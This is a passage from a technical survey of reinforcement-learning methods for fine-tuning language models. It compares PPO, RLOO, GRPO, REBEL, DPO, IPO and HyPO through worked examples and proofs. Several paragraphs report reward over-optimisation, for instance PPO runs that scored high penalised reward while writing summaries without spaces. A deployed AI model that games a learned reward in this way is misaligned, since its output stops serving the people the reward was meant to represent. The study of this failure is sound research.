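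In the example, with unlimited samples, the clipped objective is at its maximum when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.16 and 0.24. It is equally high at 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so it does not favour the policy closer to the old one. The second policy never generates B, which the old policy generated 30% of the time, so its KL(π_old ‖ π) is infinite.

A network can easily cross such a flat region because all responses share the same parameters. A step that lowers B's probability raises the others, including C's, even when C's samples no longer contribute a gradient. Wang and colleagues proved that a ratio already outside the range moves further out whenever the rest of the batch pushes the parameters in that direction. In a million samples from standard control tasks, they found that this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4,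 although the nominal limit was 1.2. Optimisers with momentum add to the problem by carrying earlier gradients forward.

Wang and colleagues also proved that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence can be infinite even if the sampled tokens' ratios stay in range, because the probability of an unsampled action can fall to zero. Bounding the divergence requires a limit on every action's ratio. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that if all ratios stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then KL(π_old ‖ π) is at most −log(1 − ε), or 0.22 for ε = 0.2. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that bounded ratios also bound total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), but that clipping doesn't ensure bounded ratios.

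The ratio is also a crude measure of how much a language model's policy has changed. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two tokens. One rises from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, a ratio of 100, although hardly any probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens, which may be the ones worth exploring, while allowing large changes to common ones. Yao and colleagues replace clipping with a smooth penalty on the absolute change in a token's probability, which pulls the policy back once the change exceeds a threshold.

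How much clipping matters in practice depends on how old the samples are. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored runs so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Clipping mattered much less when Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models. It affected less than 5% of the loss terms in a typical batch, and removing it slightly improved the reward. They argue that a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so large, destructive updates are rare.

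That finding comes from a set-up with nearly on-policy samples. Yao and colleagues describe current practice as less on-policy, because developers split large batches into many gradient steps and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Some control on the size of updates is more useful under these conditions, even if the standard clip is a poor way to provide it.

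### Dropping the value network

The value network provides a baseline, but other baselines take less compute. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, is the plain policy gradient with a simple baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues use the average of all rewards seen so far in training as the baseline. They treat the whole response as a single action, so every token gets the same advantage. This baseline ignores the prompt, so an average answer to an easy prompt gets a positive advantage, and an excellent answer to a hard one may get a negative advantage.

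REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K responses to each prompt and compares each with the others:

Â_i = R_i − (average of the other K − 1 rewards).

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. Including it would multiply every advantage by (K − 1)/K, a reduction of one quarter with four responses. Changing the learning rate can undo this. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RLOO has lower variance than plain REINFORCE and needs no memory for a value network.

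Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also samples a group of responses per prompt. Its advantage is

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If A, B and C each appear once, GRPO gives advantages of 0, −1.22 and 1.22, and RLOO gives 0, −1.5 and 1.5. Both differ from the true advantages of 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1 because three samples give a poor estimate of the policy's average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, so it can take several steps per batch. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

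Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division because of this weighting, but notes that a rare success on a hard problem may be just the signal needed for training. Without the division, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by (K − 1)/K. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero under either method, so the prompt contributes only the penalty.

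| Method | Baseline | Credit | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value network | Per token | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | Whole response | No |
| RLOO | Average of the prompt's other responses | Whole response | No |
| GRPO | Average of the prompt's responses | Whole response | Yes |

### What PPO costs and what it offers

PPO with a learned reward keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the value network is typically as large as the policy. It also needs more memory than a frozen model of the same size, because training requires storing gradients and optimiser state. Huang and colleagues had to move the reference policy and the reward model out of GPU memory in their runs with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

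PPO's other large use of compute is generating answers, which RLOO, GRPO and REBEL also have to do. Lambert writes that this gets worse with reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens. In a synchronised system, most of the hardware sits idle until the longest answer in the batch is complete. Many developers therefore generate and train at the same time on separate machines, so the samples come from a slightly older version of the model.

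PPO is also easy to implement incorrectly. Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, many of which look trivial. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes token probabilities impossible to reproduce, so the ratios no longer start at 1. If the end-of-text token is also used for padding, the fine-tuned model may never learn to stop. Rescaling the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 led to shorter summaries.

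Even with all of this fixed, results varied between random seeds. Two of their runs with one-billion-parameter models over-optimised the reward. These runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and had higher penalised rewards than the others, but their summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues, who designed REBEL partly to avoid PPO's complexity, add that clipping wastes data because a clipped sample contributes no gradient.

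With a value network, PPO can assign credit to single tokens. If one wrong step spoils an otherwise sound answer, a good value network lowers the advantage of that step without lowering the others, whereas RLOO, GRPO and the pairwise regression loss apply one number to the whole response. Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that token-level credit is useful when the only real reward comes at the end, and their whole-response methods did at least as well as token-level ones. But they tested summaries and dialogue replies, with average lengths of roughly 100 tokens or fewer. In a 10,000-token answer, a value network has far more tokens to assign credit to, and predicting the outcome from a partial answer may also be much harder.

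PPO's other advantage is that it makes several updates from each batch, which matters when generation is slow. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Schulman and colleagues found that taking repeated steps on the same data with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large updates. However, reusing a batch doesn't require a value network. GRPO reuses batches with the same clipped ratio, and REBEL does so without a ratio, because its squared loss compares log-probabilities with a fixed target and stays valid whichever policy generated the responses.

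## When the two methods make the same update

Reward regression and the policy gradient initially move the model in the same direction on responses generated by the current policy, and some versions of the two methods make identical updates throughout training.

### The first step on fresh pairs

Suppose the policy equals the reference policy, as it does at the start of training and of every REBEL round. All log-ratios are then zero, and the gradient of the pairwise squared loss is

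−2β · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] · [∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. Two of them combine one response's reward with the other response's ∇log π. The policy draws the two responses independently, and ∇log π averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy, so these two products average to zero. Each of the other two averages to the policy gradient ∇J. The gradient of the loss is therefore −4β · ∇J on average, so a gradient descent step on the loss follows the policy gradient on average.

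In the three-response example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and a softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. The update from each pair then raises the better response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, which is proportional to the reward gap.

| Pair | Chance of drawing it | Reward gap | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
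| A and B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 1 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0.12 | 2 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total | | | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.44 |

The policy gradient with respect to the logits is each response's probability times its advantage, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.27 and 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. The totals in the table are twice these numbers. This constant factor changes only the size of the step, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

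*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to any number of responses per prompt. The first step on the squared loss over all pairs is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline. β therefore affects the direction of training only if training takes more than one step before resetting the reference.

### Equality with RLOO throughout training

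The two methods' updates can still match after the first step if the reference stays fixed and the policy writes new responses before every update. If R(x, y) again stands for the reward after the KL penalty, the pairwise squared loss is the square of R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂). The same multiplication as before, with R in place of r, gives −4β times the gradient of the full objective, including the penalty, whatever the current policy.

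Sun and colleagues prove a stronger version for the leave-one-out squared loss in the RPO family. With K fresh responses and the reward multiplier set to 1, this loss has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as RLOO with the KL penalty in the reward. This holds for every batch, not just on average. Each response's error minus the average error on the others is RLOO's advantage with the sign reversed. Sun and colleagues therefore treat online RPO with this loss and RLOO as one method in their experiments.

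The result depends on holding the samples fixed when differentiating. Training code does this automatically because it treats the responses as fixed text and differentiates only their log-probabilities. But the loss is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy also changes which pairs come up. Including this effect in the derivative would favour policies that avoid pairs with large errors. In the example with β = 1, the first step would be 0.68, −1.27 and 0.59. This raises A more than C, even though C has the higher reward, because A's reward lies between the other two, so its pairs have smaller gaps.

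The KL penalty alone behaves similarly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it on sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence's gradient. The plain log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient on fixed samples averages to zero, so adding it directly to the loss would not restrain the policy.

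The equality also depends on using the squared distance. With RPO's KL distance, a pair's contribution to the update does not grow in proportion to its reward gap. A gap of 2 contributes only about 1.6 times as much as a gap of 1, so the first step in the example is proportional to 0.023, −0.115 and 0.092. This is close to the policy gradient's direction, but a few very large gaps would make the two directions differ more.

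### One Gauss-Newton step is a natural policy gradient step

An ordinary gradient step treats equal changes in any parameter as equally large, even though some parameters affect the policy's output far more than others. The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, instead measures a step by how far it moves the policy in KL divergence. It multiplies the policy gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F = E[∇log π · ∇log πᵀ], which measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the response probabilities.

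Gao and colleagues show that the same step comes out of REBEL's regression if one solves it with the Gauss-Newton method, a standard technique for least-squares problems:

1. Replace each log-ratio with its straight-line approximation, ∇log π_t(y | x) · δ, where δ is the change in the parameters.
2. The loss is now an ordinary linear regression of reward gaps on differences in ∇log π_t, with δ as the unknown coefficients.
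3. Solve that regression exactly, taking the smallest δ if several fit equally well.

When both responses come from the current policy, the solution is δ = (1/β) · F⁻¹ · ∇J, which is the natural policy gradient step. If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse replaces it. If one response in each pair comes from a dataset instead, the formula keeps its form, but F and the gradient are averages over an equal mixture of the policy and the dataset.

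In the example with β = 1, the step changes the logits by 0, −1 and 1. The probabilities become 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471, which is the exact optimum. One step is enough because differences in log-ratios are linear in the logits, so the linear approximation in the first stage is exact. The ordinary gradient raises C's logit by less than it lowers B's because C appears less often in the samples, and the Fisher matrix corrects for that. For a neural network, the linear approximation holds only near the starting point, so one step would not reach the optimum.

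Nobody runs REBEL this way on a large model, because F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues use the standard optimiser AdamW instead. With a single plain gradient step on a fresh batch, REBEL would be an ordinary policy gradient method. Fitting the regression fully would bring it close to a natural gradient step or the exact KL-regularised update. In practice, REBEL falls somewhere between these, and its convergence guarantees assume that the regression fits well. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage over RLOO to the Fisher matrix, but that explanation holds only to the extent that a few passes of AdamW come close to solving the regression.

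### The other response as a baseline

The Gauss-Newton calculation also shows that, with limited data, pairing makes each response's reward a baseline for the other. The step weights each response's ∇log π by r(x, y) − r(x, y′), its own reward minus its partner's, just as RLOO does with two responses. This baseline is random, but it leaves the average gradient unchanged because the policy samples the two responses independently, which satisfies the condition given in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026).

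One can measure the noise in the example by adding the variances of the three logit gradients, estimated from two responses. The total is 0.43 with raw rewards and 0.37 with pairing. This gain is small, but reward scores have no natural zero, so a reward model could equally well score every response ten points higher. The total would then rise to 37 with raw rewards but stay at 0.37 with pairing. Subtracting the exact mean reward would lower the total to 0.15. The reward of a single partner response is therefore a noisy baseline, which is one reason to sample more than two responses per prompt.

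### Several steps on one batch

After the first step, the responses in a batch no longer come from the current policy, and the two methods begin to differ. Expanding the squared loss shows why. Writing d for the difference between the two log-ratios and Δ for the reward gap,

(β · d − Δ)² = Δ² − 2β · Δ · d + β² · d².

The first term is constant. The second is a policy-gradient loss with the same weight at every step. The third has no gradient at the start, when d is zero, and opposes further change in the policy more strongly as d grows. The gradients of the second and third terms cancel when β · d equals Δ. Yao, Chen and colleagues rewrite the Kimi loss in the same way, as a REINFORCE loss plus a penalty on the squared log-ratio.

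With only the middle term, nothing limits how far the policy moves. In the example, repeated steps on the same large batch would keep changing the logits in the proportions 0.05, −0.27 and 0.22 until C had nearly all the probability. Regression on that batch stops at probabilities of 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471.

The effect of the third term depends on β and the number of steps. It was probably negligible in the REBEL chat round with β at one millionth, so the loss was close to a plain policy-gradient loss on pre-generated pairs.

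Fitting pairs also makes the software more complicated. A policy-gradient loss can be computed separately for each response once its advantage is known, so training systems split batches freely to balance the load and save memory. The pairwise loss needs the current probabilities of both responses at once, so both have to be in the same small batch. Yao, Chen and colleagues argue that this makes REBEL less efficient on existing systems.

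### Responses from another policy

Next, suppose the responses in the example are drawn uniformly, so A, B and C each appear a third of the time. Their average reward is now 1, and the first step becomes proportional to 0, −1 and 1. A no longer gets a push, because its reward equals the new average. This is no longer the policy gradient. (It matches the natural gradient step, but only because the sampling is uniform and each response has its own logit.)

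Changing how often each pair is sampled doesn't change the exact minimiser. The optimal policy fits the reward gap of every pair, so its loss is zero however often each pair appears. No other policy has zero loss, because every response is still sampled. If response C were missing from the data, many policies would fit equally well. The sampling would also affect a network that cannot fit every gap, because frequent pairs would count for more in the loss.

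*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves the general version. For any fixed source of responses, the gradient of the squared loss equals, up to a constant, a policy-gradient formula with the KL penalty in the reward and the group mean as the baseline. When the responses come from another policy, this formula no longer gives the gradient of J, but it is still zero at the optimal policy, where R is the same for every response and so all advantages are zero.

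Both the baseline and the penalty are essential here. On samples from the current policy, a baseline only reduces noise. But under uniform sampling with β = 1, the update at the optimal policy would be −0.11, 0.27 and −0.16 without a baseline, which raises B, the worst response. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) also states that applying the on-policy KL-regularised gradient unchanged to off-policy data does not lead to the optimal policy.

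Dropping the penalty causes a different failure. Yao, Chen and colleagues give an example with three responses, which have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. Every REINFORCE step with a mean baseline changes their logits in the proportions −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second-best response gets the largest increase because it is common in the data, so the policy converges on it. Fitting the squared loss to the same data, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, would put 88% of the probability on the best response.

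Cao and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, an update of this kind can leave the optimal policy unchanged only if it weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. That ratio is a product over tokens, so if every token is 1% more likely under the new policy, the weight on a 1,000-token response is about 21,000. The penalty avoids such weights, but the proof for it assumes that the last action determines the next state. This holds when a model only writes text, but not when it uses tools that return random results.

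### Clipping and token-level credit

From the second step on a batch, PPO's clipping and the squared loss limit the policy differently. At the optimum in the example, C's probability is 2.36 times its starting value and B's is 0.32 times. Regression can make both changes on one batch, but with PPO's usual clip range, samples of C and B stop contributing to the gradient long before the probabilities have changed that much.

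Gao and colleagues object that the clip range is the same for every response, while a KL penalty lets some ratios change a lot as long as the policy as a whole stays close. This flexibility is a disadvantage when the reward model makes mistakes, because an undeserved high score raises the regression target in proportion but doesn't widen the clip range.

PPO also normally computes its advantages, including the KL penalty, once per batch. The penalty therefore doesn't grow as the policy moves within that batch, and clipping is the main limit on how far it moves. Yao, Chen and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and out-of-date samples. Removing GRPO's probability ratio but keeping the clipping rule made almost no difference, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the clip range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3 sped up learning without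 making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model. In these runs, clipping seems to have mainly limited the policy's movement, as the d² term does in regression.

PPO's value network creates another difference. Sun and colleagues state that their framework does not connect to PPO, because RPO works on whole responses and cannot assign credit to single tokens. With λ = 1, token-level credit changes the noise in PPO's first step on fresh samples, but on average the step still follows the policy gradient. With λ below 1, errors in the value network can turn that step away from the direction that regression and RLOO share.

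## Proofs about training on a fixed dataset

On a fixed dataset, the gradient of the regression loss is no longer the policy gradient, but the loss can still reach its minimum at the right policy. Fisch and colleagues proved this for reward distillation under four conditions:

- The reference policy gives every possible response a probability above zero.
- The process that generates the data can produce every prompt with every pair of responses.
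- The reward of every response is a fixed, finite number.
- Training finds an exact minimiser of the average loss among all possible policies.

Then, for any β above zero, the policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the objective J.

The optimal policy π_opt has zero loss on every pair, so zero is the minimum. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so its value of log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) must equal that of π_opt. For each prompt, the two policies' log-probabilities can therefore differ only by a constant shared by all responses. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the constant is zero.

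A language model gives every string some probability, so pairs sampled from one formally meet the second condition. But the theorem is about the average loss over unlimited data, and a real dataset has only a few responses to each prompt. The theorem also guarantees the optimum only for the reward that the policy distils, and that reward may be wrong.

### When a response is missing

If the data include responses A and B from the running example but not C, the loss determines only the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is (0.5/0.3) · e = 4.53. The table lists three policies that fit the data perfectly and gives the value of J for each (with β = 1) under two assumptions about C's reward.

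| C | A | B | Loss on the data | J if C's reward is 2 | J if C's reward is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0 | 1.14 | −4.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.73 | −10.07 |

C's final probability depends on the starting point and the network. If each response has its own logit and training starts at the reference policy, gradient descent raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. The final probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.683, 0.151 and 0.166. In a real network, all responses share parameters, so training on A and B also changes C's logit.

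That sharing can even supply the missing information. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that carries over to A, B and C. Suppose the network's structure forces C's logit to change by twice the change in A's logit minus the change in B's. The rewards happen to follow the same rule, since 2 = 2 × 1 − 0, so fitting A and B alone produces the exact optimum of 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471.

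They also simulated this with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. A falling probability for preferred responses therefore does not always mean failure. But when the responses had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen ones even though it had no information about their quality.

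### Why DPO's optimum can be degenerate

DPO can also fail even on responses that are in the data. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Training can then fit each pair independently. The loss on a pair, −log σ(gap), approaches zero only as the implicit-reward gap goes to infinity, so at every global minimum each losing response has probability zero. The winning responses only need probabilities above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that never appear in the data.

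Suppose A beat B in their only comparison. With β = 1, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.18 has a DPO loss of 0.31. A policy that gives A 0.001, B one billionth and the rest to gibberish has a loss of about 0.000002. Raising β doesn't remove the problem, because an infinite gap between the log-probabilities of A and B is still optimal, and β only changes how fast training approaches that gap.

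This happens because one label isn't enough to estimate how often A would win. If the true reward gap is 1, B should win 27% of comparisons, so a hundred labels on this pair would probably include some wins for B, and DPO's best gap would then be finite. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few at most, so the assumption of disjoint pairs is more realistic than it looks.

Fisch and colleagues also study a toy language model that chooses each word independently of the others. They prove that DPO training steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability and favours text that repeats the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary has five words and "the film was great" is preferred to "the film was dull". Both start with a probability of 0.0016. Training raises the logit of "great" and lowers that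 of "dull" by the same amount. Once each has moved by 2, the preferred response's probability has fallen to 0.0006, while that of "great great great great" has risen from 0.0016 to 0.24.

Reward distillation stops because its target is finite. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the two logits in the film example move by 0.5 each, and the winner's probability rises to 0.0022. A reward gap of 4 would take it to 0.0006, so a finite target doesn't guarantee a good result. For A and B, the distillation optimum sets B's probability at 0.22 times A's, whatever A's is. A loser's probability therefore never has to go to zero while the winner's stays above zero. But both can still become tiny if a response missing from the dataset takes the rest of the probability.

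### Guarding against a wrong reward model

A finite target is only as good as the reward model that supplies it. The pessimistic version of distillation considers a family of plausible reward models and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. It maximises

min over r in the family of ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π and E_ref are averages over the responses of the trained policy and the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's average removes constant differences between the models' scores.

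Suppose two reward models both score A as 1 and B as 0, but one scores C as 2 and the other as 0. With β = 1, the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.655, 0.145 and 0.2. It shifts probability from B to A, where the models agree, and leaves C at its reference probability.

Fisch and colleagues prove that this solution can be found by taking the optimal policy for each reward in the family and choosing the one with the smallest forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This works because the best value the objective can reach with a single reward equals β times the forward KL of that reward's optimal policy. The least favourable reward is therefore the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference.

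The proof swaps the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards. This step is valid if the family includes every weighted average of its members, but it can fail if the family has only a few models. With just the two models above, the theorem would give the probabilities 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108, which are optimal for the second model. Under the first model, this policy scores −0.06 on the objective, worse than the reference policy's 0. Once the family includes the averages, the theorem gives the correct probabilities of 0.655, 0.145 and 0.2.

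In practice, training adds a small multiple of the forward KL to the distillation loss. Fisch and colleagues show that this guards against a wrong reward even with one reward model, because it implicitly accounts for every reward whose gaps are close enough to that model's on average. The penalty also solves the missing-response problem if training estimates it on samples from the reference policy, which would include C. Among the policies that fit A and B exactly, the forward KL is smallest when C keeps its reference probability of 0.2. If training estimates the penalty only on responses in the dataset, C's probability falls towards zero.

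If the family is too small, it may not contain a good approximation to people's preferences. If it is too large, some member will penalise almost any change, so the policy barely moves.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, raise a more basic objection to the version that adds this penalty to DPO. They prove that this version can fail to match a good policy that the data cover well, unless the set of policies the network can represent is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. For language models, this set isn't convex.

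### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues compare how much of the response space the reference policy must cover for different methods to work, assuming that it also generated the data. Global coverage means that some constant C_glo satisfies

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy and every response. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. In the three-response example, C_glo is 5. For long texts, it is astronomically large. Local coverage requires a bound of this kind only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

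Under global coverage, DPO has a performance guarantee. If the policy's implicit reward matches the true reward with a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its value of J falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times C_glo · √ε.

Without global coverage, DPO can fail completely. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, of which the reference policy can produce only the first two. If β = 1 and the policy's implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both, each has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Because the reference policy gives this response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞, even though the error on the data is small. A real language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, but the KL divergence can still be large. If the reference probability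 were e^(−100), the third response alone would add about 9 to it.

Local coverage is enough for on-policy methods. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference. The shortfall is then at most a constant times C_local · √ε, where ε is now the reward model's error. An on-policy method measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy moves to responses that the reference rarely produces. Offline methods apply the constraint only to responses in the data.

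The on-policy result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for the learned reward, which PPO may not reach. The local region can also be very large. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, its radius is 200, more than twice the divergence of the PPO runs that produced summaries without spaces. Even a small divergence allows huge probability ratios on rare responses. A policy can move 10% of its probability to a response whose reference probability is e^(−100) with a divergence of about 10. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that KL-penalised methods can't succeed with coverage of the best policy alone.

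Theorists aim for guarantees that require the data to cover only the best policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues measure coverage of a policy π by averaging π/π_ref over the responses of π. In the example, this coefficient is 1.5 for the optimal policy and 5 for a policy that always answers C. If a guarantee depends only on the first number, poor coverage of bad policies does not weaken it.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that can compete with any policy the data cover, but Song and colleagues consider it computationally intractable for language models. χPO, a practical alternative from Huang, Zhan and colleagues, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the implicit reward with log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref. For a response that has become a hundred times more likely, the first expression is 4.6 and the second is 104.6, so a moderate reward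 gap no longer justifies an extreme change in probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, χPO can also compete with any policy the data cover. This suggests that some over-optimisation on fixed data comes from the algorithm and not just from a lack of information.

### What carries over to reward distillation

Song and colleagues prove the failure for DPO and IPO and conjecture that it extends to other offline methods. Their IPO proof also works for reward distillation with almost no change. In their example, minimising IPO's squared loss exactly fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two covered responses but leaves the third response's probability unconstrained. Replacing IPO's target with a reward gap changes that ratio, but the third probability is still unconstrained. Limiting the reward model's scores doesn't help, because the loss never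 compares the policy with the reward model on a response missing from the dataset.

Their positive result for DPO also extends to reward distillation. The proof requires only that the implicit reward gaps be close to the true gaps on pairs from the reference policy. For reward distillation, the mean squared error in these gaps is at most twice the sum of the policy's error in fitting the reward model and the reward model's error in matching the true reward. Reward distillation therefore has a guarantee under global coverage, but with an extra source of error that DPO doesn't have.

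If distillation fits every reward gap exactly, its policy is identical to the on-policy optimum by the theorem at the start of this section, so the better guarantee applies. The two policies differ when the fit is only good on average over the data. The advantage comes from training on the policy's own responses, not from the policy-gradient loss, so an on-policy regression method that reaches the same optimum has the same guarantee.

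### Adding fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues use this analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed preference pairs and adds a penalty on KL(π ‖ π_ref). HyPO estimates this KL term from fresh responses, which need no labels or reward model. In theory, DPO would need only local coverage if training could exclude policies too far from the reference, and the penalty is a practical substitute for that restriction.

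They tested it on Reddit summarisation with Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge on 600 posts and averaging over three random seeds.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Both methods use the same labels, so the difference must come from the penalty on fresh samples. KL divergence clearly fell for both model sizes. The gain in win rate is more convincing for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. Both methods used β = 0.05, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain DPO could have achieved with a larger β. HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO.

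HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than an implicit one, an explanation that isn't part of their coverage argument. They also report better chat results for HyPO than for DPO, but HyPO included an extra length penalty in that comparison.

### The shape of the loss

The shape of the loss determines whether a nearly minimal loss implies a small error on the data, and coverage determines how well that accuracy carries over to other responses. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves a bound that includes both. It measures success by the KL divergence from a target policy to the learned one. For DPO, the target is π_opt if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also measures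 a policy by its closeness to the optimum, because a policy can have a high average reward even when the variety of its responses has collapsed.

The bound is looser when coverage is worse or the loss is flatter around its minimum. The logistic loss flattens quickly as the gap grows, with a curvature (second derivative) of 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. At large gaps, a policy can therefore be far from the target while its loss is almost minimal. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere.

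The coverage condition concerns only the target policy, so it looks weaker than Song and colleagues'. But the theorem also assumes that no policy's probabilities are too close to zero, so the target gives even gibberish some probability. The data must therefore include gibberish unless the network generalises correctly, though gibberish can be about as rare in the data as in the target's own outputs.

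Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing DPO with IPO on Reddit summarisation, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, both methods improved quickly at first. DPO peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed stable. By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the measured curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply under DPO and only mildly under IPO.

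This supports the squared loss, but IPO's fixed target represents people's preferences only crudely. In the theory, the target fits best when the chance of winning rises linearly with the reward gap. Reward distillation has the same curvature without this restriction because the reward model supplies the targets. But developers usually train the reward model with the logistic loss, so some of the difficulty moves to that stage.

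### Knowing the size of a reward gap

A preference label contains little information about large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons if the gap is 5 and once in 22,000 if it is 10. Distinguishing these cases using only labels takes hundreds of comparisons, whereas one accurate rating of each response is enough. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such ratings help.

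They start from existing bounds for methods that use only labels, which grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, R_max. They then assume that each rating gap equals the true gap plus random noise with variance V, and derive a new bound for reward distillation. With N pairs, the shortfall in J is at most of order

√( C_max · (V + R_max²) · log(number of policies) / N ),

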